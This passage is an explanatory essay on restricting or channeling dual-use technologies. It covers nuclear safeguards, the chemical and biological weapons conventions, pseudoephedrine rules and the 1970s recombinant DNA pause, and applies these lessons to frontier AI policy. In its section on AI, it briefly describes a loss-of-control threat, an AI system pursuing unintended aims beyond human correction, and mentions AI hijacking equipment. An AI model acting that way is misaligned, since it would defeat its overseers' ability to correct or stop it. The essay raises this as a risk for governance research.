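# Restricting or Channeling a Dual-Use Technology: The Historical Record and Its Lessons for Frontier AI

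## What does it mean to restrict or to channel a dual-use technology?

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Nuclear fission is used in both power stations and bombs, and the laboratory skills needed to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. Since 1945, governments have responded to several such technologies in two broad ways. Restricting a technology means withholding it from most or all users through bans, secrecy, moratoriums or export denials. Channeling it means keeping it in use but steering it toward permitted users and purposes through licenses, conditions, supervision or incentives. The same choice now arises for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can find flaws in software is as useful to someone who wants to exploit them as to someone who wants to fix them.

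### Two meanings of "dual use"

The older meaning of "dual-use" comes from trade law. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its own regulation, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The newer meaning covers technology that can do both good and harm. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* traces it to an Australian experiment, made public in 2001, in which researchers inadvertently created a mousepox virus that was 100% lethal. By 2004 the US National Academy of Sciences was defining the problem in biology as one technology that serves both "human betterment" and bioterrorism, as Harris, Acton and Lin recount in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Some analysts count accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

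These meanings only partly overlap. An army doctor who treats post-traumatic stress with a psychoactive drug is putting it to a use that is both military and beneficial. A highly lethal virus is dangerous, but most armies would find it a poor weapon because nobody can control its spread after release, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. The difference also matters for policy. Export controls suit technologies with civil and military customers, but the National Academies rejected them in 2004 and 2017 as a way to govern risky research in the life sciences.

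Taken loosely, either meaning covers nearly everything. Kanetake, writing on export control, gives the example of a golf club, which is sports equipment or a weapon depending on who holds it. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, sensibly proposes that the label should depend on whether people actually have the capacity and the will to misuse the thing, not on the bare possibility of misuse. The benefit-and-harm meaning, with Forge's limit, fits AI better, because much of the worry about AI concerns criminals and small groups.

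### One medicine under two regimes

Pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose, but it is also a raw material for methamphetamine. New Zealand made cold medicines containing it prescription-only in 2011 for that reason, according to the country's Ministry of Health. It relaxed this rule on 21 March 2024. The *Medicines (Pseudoephedrine) Amendment Regulations 2024* allow pharmacists to sell the medicine without a prescription, in packs of limited size. According to the ministry's guidance, the buyer must first consult the pharmacist, who records the buyer's name and address and may refuse the sale.

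Both rules formally channel the medicine, since neither forbids it, but the prescription rule came close to a ban in practice. 1News' *Cold and flu meds with pseudoephedrine now back on the shelves* (2024) called it a ban, and the ministry had warned that the date of sale would depend on when suppliers could bring the products back to the New Zealand market. Presumably few firms want to stock a cold remedy that requires a doctor's visit. A strict enough condition can therefore take a product off the market without a legal ban, so it makes sense to classify a regime by what users can actually get.

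Most regimes combine restriction and channeling, as the EU's export law does. An exporter of a listed item, such as a laser or nuclear equipment, needs authorization. For Japan, Canada, the United States and a few other trusted destinations, a general authorization can cover the shipment in advance. For other destinations, the exporter may have to apply for an individual license, valid for up to two years, and tell the authorities who will use the item and for what purpose. Unlisted items still need permission if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and member states may ban some exports on grounds of public security or human rights. In 2022 the EU removed Russia from its general authorizations because of the attack on Ukraine, although the goods on the list had not changed.

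Nuclear policy also combined restriction and channeling, on a larger scale. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, describes how governments spread nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use from the 1950s on, while other agreements restricted the transfer of material for bombs.

### A scale of instruments

The main instruments run roughly from the most restrictive to the least:

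| Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids people to make, own or use the technology |
| Moratorium | Halts work for a time, usually while experts assess the risk |
| Secrecy | Keeps the knowledge from nearly everyone, for example through government classification |
| Export denial | Leaves the technology in use at home and refuses it to some or all foreign buyers |
| License | Lets particular users go ahead once an official has approved them |
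| Conditions of use | Opens the technology to anyone who accepts certain limits, such as a maximum quantity or a record of the sale |
| Tiered access | Gives vetted users capabilities that the general public does not get |
| Subsidy for safer uses | Forbids nothing, and pays for safer products or research |

The line between restricting and channeling a technology is blurry, but it falls somewhere near licensing. A licensing office that refuses nearly every applicant is effectively banning the technology. A moratorium may become the first stage of supervised use, as it did for genetic engineering after the 1975 Asilomar conference. Export denial, which the US government applied to two AI models in June 2026, restricts foreigners but may leave domestic users unrestricted.

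Nearly all of these instruments need a chokepoint, which is a scarce input or stage that users can't avoid and where a government can enforce a rule. For pseudoephedrine, it is the pharmacy counter. Physical things make better chokepoints than knowledge does. Vermeer finds that tools for governing nonphysical assets, including classification, are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective regimes have mostly focused on physical assets. This is a reason to expect less from secrecy when it is used alone.

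### The Collingridge dilemma

A government also has to decide when to act. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes a 1980 passage in which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explains why the timing is difficult. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow." Companies have invested, users have rearranged their lives around the technology, and an industry with money at stake resists change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the example of the car. Society put millions of polluting cars on the road before it began to clean them up.

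Collingridge advised governments to keep control possible by favoring choices they could later correct and by maintaining several technical options, so that no single one became indispensable. A system of many small units is easier to change than one made up of a few huge plants with specialized infrastructure.

Outcomes in the decades since have been better than the bleakest reading of the dilemma would suggest, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers an explanation. It separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it, and looks for cases in which at least one of them was strong. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine, for example, still emits pollutants that regulators understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation are much harder to analyze, but competent organizations run them, with standard designs or in relatively few facilities,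 so regulators could build redundant precautions into the equipment and the training. Governments have leverage over the scientific research they fund, and the US government used it when it suspended funding for certain experiments on lethal influenza viruses.

AI more closely resembles the article's hard cases. When a technology creates a general capability, its risks depend on how people use it. Controls on the technology itself are therefore difficult to enact and may restrict the wrong thing, while controls on behavior are harder to monitor and conflict with civil liberties, as the history of gun control illustrates. The article classes artificial intelligence among weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities. A rule based on that name is likely to cover too much or too little, and a small technical change may be enough to evade it.

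### Steering by order of arrival

The approaches above apply to one technology at a time, but another approach is to consider which technologies should come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing down technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speeding up those that reduce it. For example, a vaccine platform is far more valuable if it exists before an engineered pathogen than if it arrives afterwards.

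*Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, adapted Bostrom's concept into a principle for research funders, regulators and companies. The principle is modeled on climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies ahead of the market. The paper proposes advancing safety technologies and low-risk substitutes as well as defensive technologies. The principle works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing, and the paper finds that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. If that is right, Collingridge's dilemma is somewhat less severe, because a government that can no longer shape the harmful technology can still speed up a countermeasure. The evidence is modest, though. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the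 peer-reviewed version, also finds that both are possible only sometimes, and a revised abstract of the working paper presents the principle as one approach among several and no substitute for broader governance.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, added a concern about centralized power. His late-2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, led to the program he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defines it as building technologies that shift the balance from attack toward defense without giving central authorities more power. Clean indoor air and secure software are typical examples. He doubts that slowing technology down can work indefinitely, because whoever cheats gets ahead, but he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far.

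The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. Although Buterin generally prefers channeling technology to restricting it, he accepts some restrictions in response. He first proposes legal liability for users and deployers of AI, and for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If something stronger proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

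### What is particular about an AI model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that performs many kinds of task. It consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts or answers well. The finished weights and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) together make up a working system. The training material includes text, computer code and much else, so a single set of weights can draft a contract and explain how a virus infects a cell. Because the model has no separate module for each purpose, a developer who tries to remove one dangerous skill risks damaging related harmless ones.

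Whether a developer hosts a model or releases its weights determines which instruments remain available. With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can refuse a request, vet customers, close an account, or tighten the rules later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. This benefits research, privacy and competition, but the developer can no longer see what users do or recall the copies. In Collingridge's terms, an open release is therefore much less correctable than a hosted one.

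Two kinds of harm are at issue and call for different remedies. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to lower the cost of attacks by doing work that had required skilled labor, which would let more people attack more targets more often. Cyberattacks and biological attacks are a particular concern. Harris and colleagues observe that in both fields attacking is generally easier than defending, and that deterrence is weaker because attackers are hard to identify.

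Loss of control is a different danger, in which the AI system itself pursues aims that its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, because the customer may be honest. A pause in development would bear on both dangers. The historical comparisons apply mainly to misuse, since uranium and ciphers have no aims of their own.

The best historical comparison for AI depends on facts about AI that are still changing. Vermeer suggests that the nuclear model may fit if dangerous AI requires large resources and physical assets that inspectors can monitor, but that genetic engineering is the closer guide if dangerous AI is easy to obtain.

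### What would count as success

A regime does well if it prevents harm, keeps the benefits of the technology and places little burden on those who carry it out. These are hard to measure even for pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that can be used to make methamphetamine. A 2005 US law put it behind the counter, with purchase limits and a logbook, and Oregon and Mississippi also required a prescription, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*. Illegal laboratories became rarer in both states, but also in surrounding states, and imports from Mexico kept methamphetamine plentiful, so the prescription rule may have prevented little harm. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no substantial increase in health providers' workload, though its information was limited. Nobody seems to have counted the people who left their colds untreated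 because of the rule.

Restricting a technology can cause deaths when its benefits are lost, as when a government blocks nuclear reactors and burns coal instead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, and an estimate that coal-fired power was still causing 13,200 deaths a year in the United States in 2010.

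Prevented harm is the hardest of the measures to assess. When catastrophes are rare, a few decades without one may reflect good management or good luck, and according to the article, even the early genetic-engineering experiments can be read either way. The record of restraint is also incomplete, because technologies that governments dropped early tend to leave few traces. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, are now little remembered, and it takes some research to learn whether fear of accidents or expense did more to end them.

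## Could treaties promote peaceful use and block weapons at the same time?

Governments first tried to restrict nuclear technology. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret by default and ended wartime cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Vermeer recounts that some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

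Secrecy had already failed when Congress wrote it into law, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. An attempt at international ownership also failed. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have handed over their dangerous nuclear activities to an international body that also controlled the raw materials, but the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that attributes the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance.

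### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed a different course in his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953. Governments would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful purposes. Congress loosened the 1946 law in 1954 so that American firms and laboratories could help other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. Suppliers mostly dealt directly with their customers, and the agency's main jobs became technical aid and inspection.

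The United States was generous partly for strategic reasons. A country that built reactors with American help would need American fuel and parts for decades. In a 1957 report quoted by Nicholas Miller (2017) in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the US National Security Council expected that American leadership in the field would persuade other countries to accept safeguards.

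Suppliers also had motives unrelated to weapons. According to Matthew Fuhrmann in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the United States helped Iran's nuclear program from 1957 to 1979 to strengthen an alliance and influence oil prices. The United States exported a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and shielded rooms in which technicians could separate plutonium. Between 1988 and 1992, under a government hostile to the United States, Iran secretly ran plutonium experiments with material irradiated in that reactor.

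### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's test

In the early 1960s President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The main response was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It is a bargain between the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and everyone else. The five may keep their weapons for now, but they promise not to help others get them and to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

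That right is broad enough that it can cover both enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for a power station or a bomb, so a member can come close to a weapon without breaking the rules. Miller cites Iran as the most recent country to use the treaty as cover in this way.

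India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, and called the test a peaceful explosion. India had promised peaceful use in its 1956 agreement with Canada, but the agreement provided for no inspections to check that it kept the promise.

Suppliers then tightened their terms. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require safeguards on what they export. During the 1970s the United States intervened against proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in every case it stopped the sale or won stricter safeguards. In 1978 it made its own nuclear exports conditional on "full-scope" safeguards, under which a customer opens all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it built without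 help. The suppliers' group did not adopt the same condition until 1992.

The suppliers did not always agree or follow their own rules. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that lacked it, but the proposal failed because members could not reach consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Two years later Congress allowed the president to waive several legal requirements for nuclear trade with India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2006) objected that the deal exempted a third of India's reactors from any inspection. The suppliers' group made an exception for India in 2008, which gave a country outside the treaty access to much of the trade that treaty members had earned by renouncing the bomb.

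Even so, weapons spread much more slowly than Kennedy had feared. Vermeer counts ten countries that have acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Dozens more could have acquired them.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and each site keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. At the end of an accounting period, inspectors check the books against the material itself:

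*unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and examine the seals and camera recordings that cover the time between visits. The measured amount rarely matches the records exactly, because some material sticks to equipment and every instrument has some error. Inspectors must therefore judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

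They also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in manufacturing. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity in time for other governments to respond. That means roughly a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing.

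This is achievable in a small facility but much harder in a large reprocessing plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the annual uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can improve detection by balancing the material accounts more often and watching the plant continuously, but accounting alone would not meet the goal. It also cannot physically stop a government from taking the material. Its value comes from the risk of being caught and from what other governments do afterwards.

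A more basic weakness is that a country can account for all its declared nuclear material while running a secret plant elsewhere. Iraq was a treaty member with inspected sites. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War ended the program. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations.

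Nuclear material accounting partly succeeded in North Korea. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency's analysis then indicated that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspection exposed the problem too late to prevent it, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

### Did peaceful assistance spread weapons?

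Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that Atoms for Peace worked against its own purpose because civilian help gave countries skills and materials they could use for a bomb. He used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, to test statistically whether recipients later sought weapons. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Training scientists or supplying a research reactor was enough to raise the risk. Fuhrmann also drew on case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no form of assistance is free of proliferation risk.

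Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek the bomb. He counted a country as having an energy program if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and compared countries that had programs with those that didn't. To analyze the start of weapons programs, he examined each country in each year from 1954, when the first power reactor joined an electricity grid, to 2000.

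| What Miller measured | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons program | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Same, if only reactors already operating count | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

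The first row appears to support Fuhrmann, but it is based on only about four starts in 780 country-years with an energy program and 11 in 5,418 without one. Rich industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs, so Miller ran nine regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Energy programs were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven of the regressions, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them. Using the broadest definition of an energy program and controlling for wealth and industry, he estimated that such a program multiplied the odds by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24.

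About 15 starts are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. A 40 percent increase in the odds of a new nuclear state would matter if it were real. His evidence against the old belief that power stations lead naturally to bombs is much stronger. Twenty-eight countries had energy programs between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Only in Argentina was a power reactor running before a weapons program began, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

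Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counted. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Fuhrmann counts these countries as having received assistance, while Miller counts them as having no energy program. Miller also left out research reactors, including the one India used for its nuclear test, although India still counts as having an energy program because of its power stations. The two findings are therefore compatible, since knowledge and research equipment may raise the risk even if commercial nuclear power does not.

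Miller's explanation for the difference is political. A power program is large and visible, and its foreign suppliers can watch it and withhold fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries operated nuclear power programs but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. However, American intelligence also overestimated weapons programs far more often in countries with power reactors (48.1 percent of assessments, against 15.2 percent for countries without them), so suspicion seems to have risen along with knowledge.

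Sweden shows how dependence could develop against a government's wishes. It set up its energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building a bomb. By the 1960s, its planners had found that American enriched fuel made better financial sense than their own design, and that fuel came with American inspections. Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss US demands over their nuclear program. Most argued for accepting the demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller concedes that these are easy cases, since both governments were friendly to Washington.

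The pressure failed when suppliers had other priorities. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while running energy programs. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders believed that apartheid would keep them under sanctions whether or not they gave up the bomb.

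Aid could also weaken a weapons program from within. In an article in Security Studies, Jacques Hymans describes how Yugoslavia received generous nuclear help from both sides in the Cold War when controls were minimal. Its scientists gained foreign contacts, which made them more willing to object or emigrate and sped up the program's collapse. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, but the case shows that training scientists abroad does not always strengthen the government that sends them.

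On balance, Atoms for Peace probably did spread the ability to make weapons. Many recipients held back from building them because they still needed supplies and their supplier was willing to cut them off. That leverage can decline. As of 2017, American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Miller was unsure whether Russia and China would enforce the rules as firmly as the United States. The bargain also left many countries close to being able to build a bomb. By Miller's count, 21 have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons.

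### Forbidding purposes instead of substances

Many dangerous chemicals and microbes have everyday uses, so negotiators of the biological and chemical weapons treaties faced a problem that nuclear negotiators had largely avoided. Plutonium has few uses outside reactors and bombs. But chlorine, which the German army used as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, also disinfects drinking water, and vaccine makers grow the organisms that cause the diseases they want to prevent. A treaty that banned everything that could serve as a weapon would shut down much of industry and medicine.

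Negotiators protected peaceful uses while banning weapons through the general purpose criterion, which prohibits a substance when someone intends it for a hostile purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same idea to toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. It permits industrial, agricultural, medical and research uses, and work on protection against chemical attack, provided the types and amounts fit the stated use. Both treaties also commit their members to peaceful scientific exchange, much as the NPT does.

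The criterion has remained useful because it does not depend on a list. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the chemical treaty's schedules of controlled substances. The treaty still prohibited it because murder is not a permitted purpose. Members added the Novichok family to the schedules the following year, which strengthened the reporting rules without changing what was legal.

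The weakness is that inspectors have to infer purpose from quantities, equipment, records and behavior. The reference to "types and quantities" helps, because a few grams of a toxin in a hospital laboratory are easier to explain than a tonne in a military depot. Defensive research on dangerous pathogens is harder to judge, since researchers may need to work with the organism they want to protect people against.

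### Inspections under one treaty and none under the other

The chemical treaty supplements its broad criterion with lists and inspections. Its three schedules rank chemicals roughly by the danger they pose and the extent of their legitimate use. Members declare their weapons, their former weapons plants, and the commercial sites that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then sends inspectors to check the declarations. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

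Eight countries declared stockpiles totaling about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors monitored the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared munitions in Kentucky in July 2023. This was 11 years after the final extended deadline, but it was the first time countries had eliminated an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

Destroying declared stockpiles did not end chemical attacks in Syria. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine was especially difficult to control because Syria could lawfully keep it for treating water. Despite the investigators' findings, Russia's veto protected Syria from punishment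 by the UN Security Council.

The biological treaty has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and was one of its three depositary governments, but around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviets greatly expanded a secret biological weapons program. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

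In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators while exposing biodefense work and trade secrets.

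The American objection has some merit. In January 1991, after a defector had told them what to look for, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They left convinced that the program was offensive, but their hosts denied it. Microbes can also multiply from a tiny sample, so biological inspectors have no threshold quantity to watch for, as nuclear inspectors do with 8 kilograms of plutonium. Equipment for making vaccines may also look much like equipment for making weapons.

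Still, routine inspection would have made the Soviet deception harder and more expensive, because the managers of such a large program would have had to repeatedly explain its buildings, staff and supplies to visitors. Inspection may not fully explain the chemical treaty's better record, since by the 1990s the Cold War was over and both Washington and Moscow had already decided to dispose of most of their chemical weapons. Verification works best when governments mostly want to comply and need assurance about each other. It can provide warning and evidence against a determined cheat, but other governments must be willing to act on them.

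### The limits of the nuclear analogy for AI

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are modeled on the most heavily inspected of these regimes. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of this idea stress its limits. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is hard to monitor, and the technology may change faster than an international agency can respond. Governments also disagree about the danger and have had no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. According to several of the works, the IAEA itself has often struggled to enforce its rules.

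Some researchers look for a physical counterpart to uranium in AI. Mauricio Baker (2023), cited by Hatz, argues that verifying AI agreements could become manageable if it focused on hardware such as advanced chips. Other researchers cited in the review caution that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no close nuclear parallel.

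Model weights pose a basic problem for safeguards because copying them leaves the original in place. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, careful accounting can reveal the loss. But an inspector could confirm that every declared copy of a model was in place and still learn nothing about undeclared copies.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against agreements that lock in one country's lead. This history also shows that governments have seriously considered proposals as radical as international ownership. Hatz argues that even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is fair, but the analogy is then more useful for testing proposals than for designing an agency.

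The biological treaty may be the closer comparison for general-purpose models. A rule against harmful purposes would be easy to write and would still allow beneficial uses. Enforcing it would require evidence of how people use the models, which is much easier to get for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

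## Why did genetic engineering move from a pause to supervised use?

The scientists who were inventing genetic engineering were the first to restrict it, whereas governments negotiated the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. In the early 1970s these scientists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. A bacterium that takes up such a gene copies it every time it divides and may also make the protein that the gene encodes, so bacteria can be used to produce human hormones or vaccine ingredients. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might also become new causes of disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and within two years the US government had a system for supervising the work.

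### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with a virus that causes tumors in some animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague worried that tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put his recombinant DNA into bacteria, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put a working foreign gene into *E. coli*, and participants at a scientific meeting asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

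Berg and ten colleagues answered with an open letter in July 1974. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and they called for scientists to hold an international conference.

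Many researchers protested the pause but complied with it. The National Library of Medicine calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was universally observed. That claim can cover only open research, because outsiders could not see into the Soviet Union's secret weapons laboratories.

About 150 participants from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with 16 journalists also attending. The participants had little data to go on. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers. They recommended that the standards be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. They judged a few kinds of experiment, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, too risky to attempt with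 any containment then available. Some prominent participants opposed the conclusions.

### Why the pause held

The technique was about two years old, and few laboratories could use it. NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, so a researcher who ignored the letter risked offending the agency that paid for the work. Scientists were also used to taking guidance from NIH committees. No company yet had a product on the market to defend.

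The terms of the pause helped too. It covered only certain experiments, and it was meant to be temporary. The letter called for a conference to decide what should happen next, which was held seven months later. A laboratory that waited lost little ground as long as its rivals waited too.

Vermeer notes that a 2023 call for a moratorium on some AI research paralleled these earlier appeals. But the conditions were very different. The leading AI companies had their own money and were already selling products, and no common funder could hold them to a pause.

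### Containment matched to estimated risk

The NIH committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied the conference's central principle, that the strength of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk." They assigned each permitted type of experiment a physical containment level for the laboratory and a biological containment level for the organism.

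| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, including safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air that always flows into the laboratory, never out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
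| EK2 | A K-12 strain altered so that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had verified by feeding it to animals |

Biological containment was a more original idea than physical containment. Airlocks and cabinets work only if people use them properly, whereas a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is still fairly safe after someone makes a mistake. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments outright, so they channeled most of the field and restricted a small part of it.

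A biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work, and NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke its guidelines. Other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines. They did not bind private companies, but most companies chose to comply. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, none of which reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

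Some towns wrote their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and Talbot reports that no member knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the residents, who had no stake in the research, recommended allowing it under the scientists' own rules, the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

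### How the rules loosened

Evidence soon suggested that the first guidelines were too strict. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH lowered most containment requirements in December 1978 and exempted the least hazardous experiments. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the revision was a struggle.

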